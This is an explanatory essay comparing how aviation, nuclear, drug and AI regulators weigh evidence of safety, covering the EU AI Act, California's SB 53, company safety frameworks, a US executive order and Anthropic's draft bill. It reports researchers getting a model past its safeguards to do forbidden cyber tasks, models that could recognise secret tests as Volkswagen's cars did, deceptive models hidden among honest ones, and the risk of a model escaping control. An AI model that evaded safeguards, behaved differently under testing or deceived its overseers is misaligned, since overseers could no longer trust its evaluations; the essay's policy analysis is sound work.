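Neither American phrase stands for a number, but the regulator's separate safety goals include numerical limits. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for regulating AI, takes these limits as a model. One goal is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to people's risk of death from other accidents. If other accidents kill five people in 10,000 each year, the limit is one death per 2 million people a year. Another goal is that damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years. A country with 100 reactors that only just met this goal would expect one such accident per century.

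### Medicines

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works, as well as adequate tests of its safety. A controlled study compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't, to separate the drug's effects from what would have happened anyway. Researchers use the same design to test whether an AI model helps novices with dangerous biology, by comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet.

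The Food and Drug Administration traditionally expected two successful trials before approving a drug. At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has a one in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial, and a one in 1,600 chance of appearing to work in two independent trials. Since 1997 the law has also allowed approval based on one trial with confirming evidence.

The evidence of safety is weaker. International guidelines suggest giving a drug for a long-term condition to about 1,500 people before approval. If none of them suffers a particular side effect, then by the rule of three it could still affect as many as one patient in 500. Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

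The tolerated risk depends on the benefit, so doctors may use a cancer drug with side effects that would rule out a headache pill. A general-purpose AI model has no single benefit to weigh, and the people at risk are often not its users.

### Why none of these regimes requires proof

The claims made under these regimes are about metal, weather, human bodies and tired operators. A proof would need a complete mathematical description of these things, which nobody has.

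Refusing permission can also harm people, because patients go without a treatment or airlines keep flying an older aircraft that may be more dangerous than the new one. A regulator that accepted only proof would approve nothing and leave people with the risks they already face.

Regulators can accept incomplete evidence because they expect to learn more and can act on what they learn, by grounding a fleet, closing a reactor or recalling a drug. This justification is much weaker for a system whose first serious accident could be irreversible, or for a model whose weights are already public.

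### The European Union

On 14 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said companies must prove that their services are safe for citizens, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*, a Greek-language report, adds that Regnier called compliance an obligation and not a choice. But when asked whether companies should stop developing models that aren't safe, Regnier referred the question to the companies.

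The EU's AI Act requires less than Regnier's words suggest. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026, in Arabic). The Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before release.

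Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice that independent experts wrote in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Under its safety chapter, a company defines its own criteria for acceptable risk, justifies them, includes a safety margin, and goes ahead only if the model meets them. It reports its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. The company must therefore produce the evidence and also proposes the standard for judging it.

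Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the company broke the Act, so the burden of proof shifts to the regulator. In late August the Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. By 11 October it was reviewing their answers, though Arab48 notes that a request for information doesn't establish a violation. The EU also tests models itself. According to Dünya's *AB'den yapay zeka şirketlerine net mesaj*, a Turkish report, the EU's cybersecurity agency has access to most of the newest models.

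Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes that year's breaches during AI companies' tests as the first test of the Commission's enforcement powers. The outcome will show how much evidence the Commission demands when a company's record conflicts with its own criteria.

### California and the companies' own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state sets no maximum risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a draft federal bill drops the words "single incident". The difference matters for a fault that causes five separate losses of $300 million, which exceed $1 billion only when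 added together.

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, so how strict the law is depends on what the company promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent.

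All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity, or wrote that they "may consider" a pause, which nobody could show they had failed to do. The scores measure only what companies wrote. A company with a vague framework may still act carefully, but outsiders can't hold it to doing so.

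In the main frameworks, companies promise some evidence before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a highly capable model. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) requires a safety case for models with certain dangerous abilities, and a company body must find that case adequate before public release.

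Companies have also withdrawn promises. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, committed it to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The third version, from February 2026, dropped that unconditional commitment. Anthropic argued that one company's pause would not make the world safer if less careful rivals continued. It now promises to report publicly and regularly on the risks of its models and its reasons for accepting them. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully.

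Anthropic's argument about rivals may be correct, but it changes the standard. A promise to pause puts the burden on the developer, because training stops unless the safeguards are ready, while a promise to publish a risk report lets training continue as the company explains the remaining risk. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry. If each company may match the least careful one, a single release can lead all of them to weaken their safeguards.

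### Washington's unpublished standard

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs US agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order sets no level of risk above which a model must stay unreleased, and it states that it authorizes no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the order rules out an "FDA for AI" but creates the measuring tool such an agency would need.

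Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the department acted after reports that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform forbidden cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic replied that other models could already do the same.

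That reply raises a question about tolerated risk, because a regulator can judge a model by everything it could help an attacker do or only by what it adds to the tools attackers already have. A model might fail the first test but pass the second, and the government had published no rule on which one applied.

Two weeks after the Fable 5 order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and in July the government cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that companies can hardly regard the framework as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the administration had decided not to publish the framework. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered,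 according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

The one good reason to keep a test secret is that a developer could train a model to recognise a published one. A reader commenting on Marcus's *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* makes this point with the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. But a government can keep the test secret and still publish the threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules for encryption worked this way for decades. Companies knew which key lengths triggered a review, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

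The White House accord of 29 September relies on auditors instead. Six companies agreed to monitor their models, check their controls internally, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord creates no legal duty, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that President Trump called it morally binding. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it also sets no auditor qualifications, testing method or requirement to publish the findings.

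On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Each company will also "aim" to have its board committee review compliance by 31 January. The accord doesn't require a favourable opinion from the auditor, so a company could meet every deadline and still release a model that its auditor considered dangerous.

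### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico reported on a bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and that no other agency could do so. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment.

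The draft bill would require the government to justify stopping a model. In 2025, several developers' tests couldn't establish whether their models would help novices make a biological weapon. Under the bill, such doubt would probably not be enough to block a release, since a judge would need evidence that the risk was real and imminent. Even strong evidence might not meet that standard if the expected attack was two years away.

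Unlike the June order, the bill provides for a published threshold, a hearing and a judge who doesn't answer to the president. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the bill is meant to let a court block a model that has dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. That aim is broader than the bill's reported wording, because a model can have weak safeguards without posing an imminent risk.

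The bill would also override some state laws, but Cimino said Anthropic would revise that part. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*, the FRONTIER Act would let the government itself halt deployment of dangerous models.

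### Proposals for a stricter test

*Affirmative safety* would reverse the burden of proof in Anthropic's draft. A regulator would list the main dangers and set a maximum probability for each, and a developer would have to show that its work stayed below those limits. The paper's sample limits are one in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, and one in 1,000 for a severe economic shock.

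These limits are illustrations. A usable version would have to specify what each probability covers. If the limit applies to each model and developers release 50 models a year, the yearly risk could reach one in 2,000 even if every model complies. A limit for the whole industry would avoid this, but the regulator would have to divide the permitted risk among competing companies.

The developer could submit evidence about a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and about the company's security and emergency plans. In one proposed test, developers receive a mixture of honest and deceptive models that behave identically on the chosen inputs, and must tell them apart by examining their internals. A developer that passed would have good evidence that its tools work, but it would still need to argue why passing implies a probability below one in 100,000. The tools also might not work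 on a different kind of deception.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a less strict system. Developers would at first voluntarily submit their models to a standards body for up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to enter the US market. Marcus welcomes this proposal. Since 2023 he has argued for a system like the one for medicines, in which independent experts weigh benefits against harms.

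In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would end only once the public strongly supported the work and there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and keep the result under control. The statement doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or define consensus. Ninety percent of researchers might agree that the risk is below one in 1,000 but disagree about whether that is safe. Researchers can also all be wrong for the same reason. But a single company would find it much harder to manufacture a consensus than to write its own favourable safety case.

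Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has suggested limiting the risk of human extinction to about one in 100 million per year. With 8 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 80 lives a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites surveys in which many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent. Spread over ten years, this would be about 1 percent a year, roughly a million times Russell's limit.

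The table compares these proposals with the rules and agreements already in place. The US pre-release framework is missing because its standard is secret.

| Regime or proposal | Who carries the burden | Tolerated risk | How sure | If evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | Manufacturer | One in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure | Calculation for hardware, disciplined development for software | No certificate |
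| UK nuclear | Operator | As low as reasonably practicable | Two lines of argument for critical software | Further measures, or no permission |
| US nuclear | Applicant | "Adequate protection" | "Reasonable assurance" | No licence |
| US medicines | Manufacturer | Depends on the benefit | Controlled trials | No approval, but monitoring covers rare side effects |
| EU AI Act and code | Developer to justify release, Commission to prove a breach | Developer's own criteria, open to challenge | No fixed level | Release possible, with later enforcement |
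| California's SB 53 | Developer to publish, state to prove a breach | Developer's own framework | No fixed level | Release possible |
| White House accord | Developer, before its own auditor and board | None stated | None stated | No legal consequence |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Government | No imminent risk above $1 billion or 50 casualties | Enough to persuade a judge | Release goes ahead |
| *Affirmative safety* | Developer | Set by the regulator, such as one in 100,000 | Enough to satisfy the regulator | No development or release |
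| 2025 statement | Whoever wants to build superintelligence | None stated | Broad scientific consensus | No development |
| Russell's limit | Developer | One in 100 million per year for extinction | None stated | No release |

### Whether an unmeetable standard is a ban

The main objection to the stricter tests is that nobody can pass them, so a law that imposed one would amount to a ban. An example from Ord and colleagues supports the first part of this objection. In it, a one in 1,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed left a risk of about one in a million, a hundred times Russell's limit. No developer has an argument about a general-purpose AI that deserves even that much confidence.

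Russell has replied that the 2025 statement demands adequate safety measures from companies whose own leaders say the technology could cause extinction, and that this isn't a ban in the usual sense. Scher and colleagues openly call their plan a halt and accept that it might last for decades. They want to prohibit new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a level that some existing models already exceed. They acknowledge that a halt would mean forgoing useful abilities and would cost companies money, and that governments are not yet willing to agree to it.

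A standard that nobody can meet today stops the activity today, whatever its supporters call it. It is a permanent ban only if no future evidence could satisfy it. The FDA rejects drugs that lack evidence, but few people call this a ban on medicine, because companies know what trials to run and some drugs pass. Developers have no comparable list of steps for meeting the call for scientific consensus. Russell's number is a clear target, but there is no known method of showing that they have reached it.

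American food law has tried a standard close to zero risk. The Delaney Clause of 1958 prohibited any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, at any dose. As chemists learned to detect smaller traces, the rule came to cover pesticide residues whose risk was tiny, and in 1992 a federal appeals court held that regulators could not make exceptions for them. In 1996 Congress replaced the rule for pesticides with "reasonable certainty" of no harm. Supporters of a strict AI standard can answer that a negligible trace of a chemical is a poor comparison for a possible extinction, for which the formula for c requires far greater confidence.

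Developers can sometimes meet a strict standard by building something narrower. If a strict rule barred the retailer's agent, for example, the retailer could use one limited to replies that staff have written in advance. Developers of superintelligence can't do this, because a system narrow enough to pass would no longer be what they set out to build.
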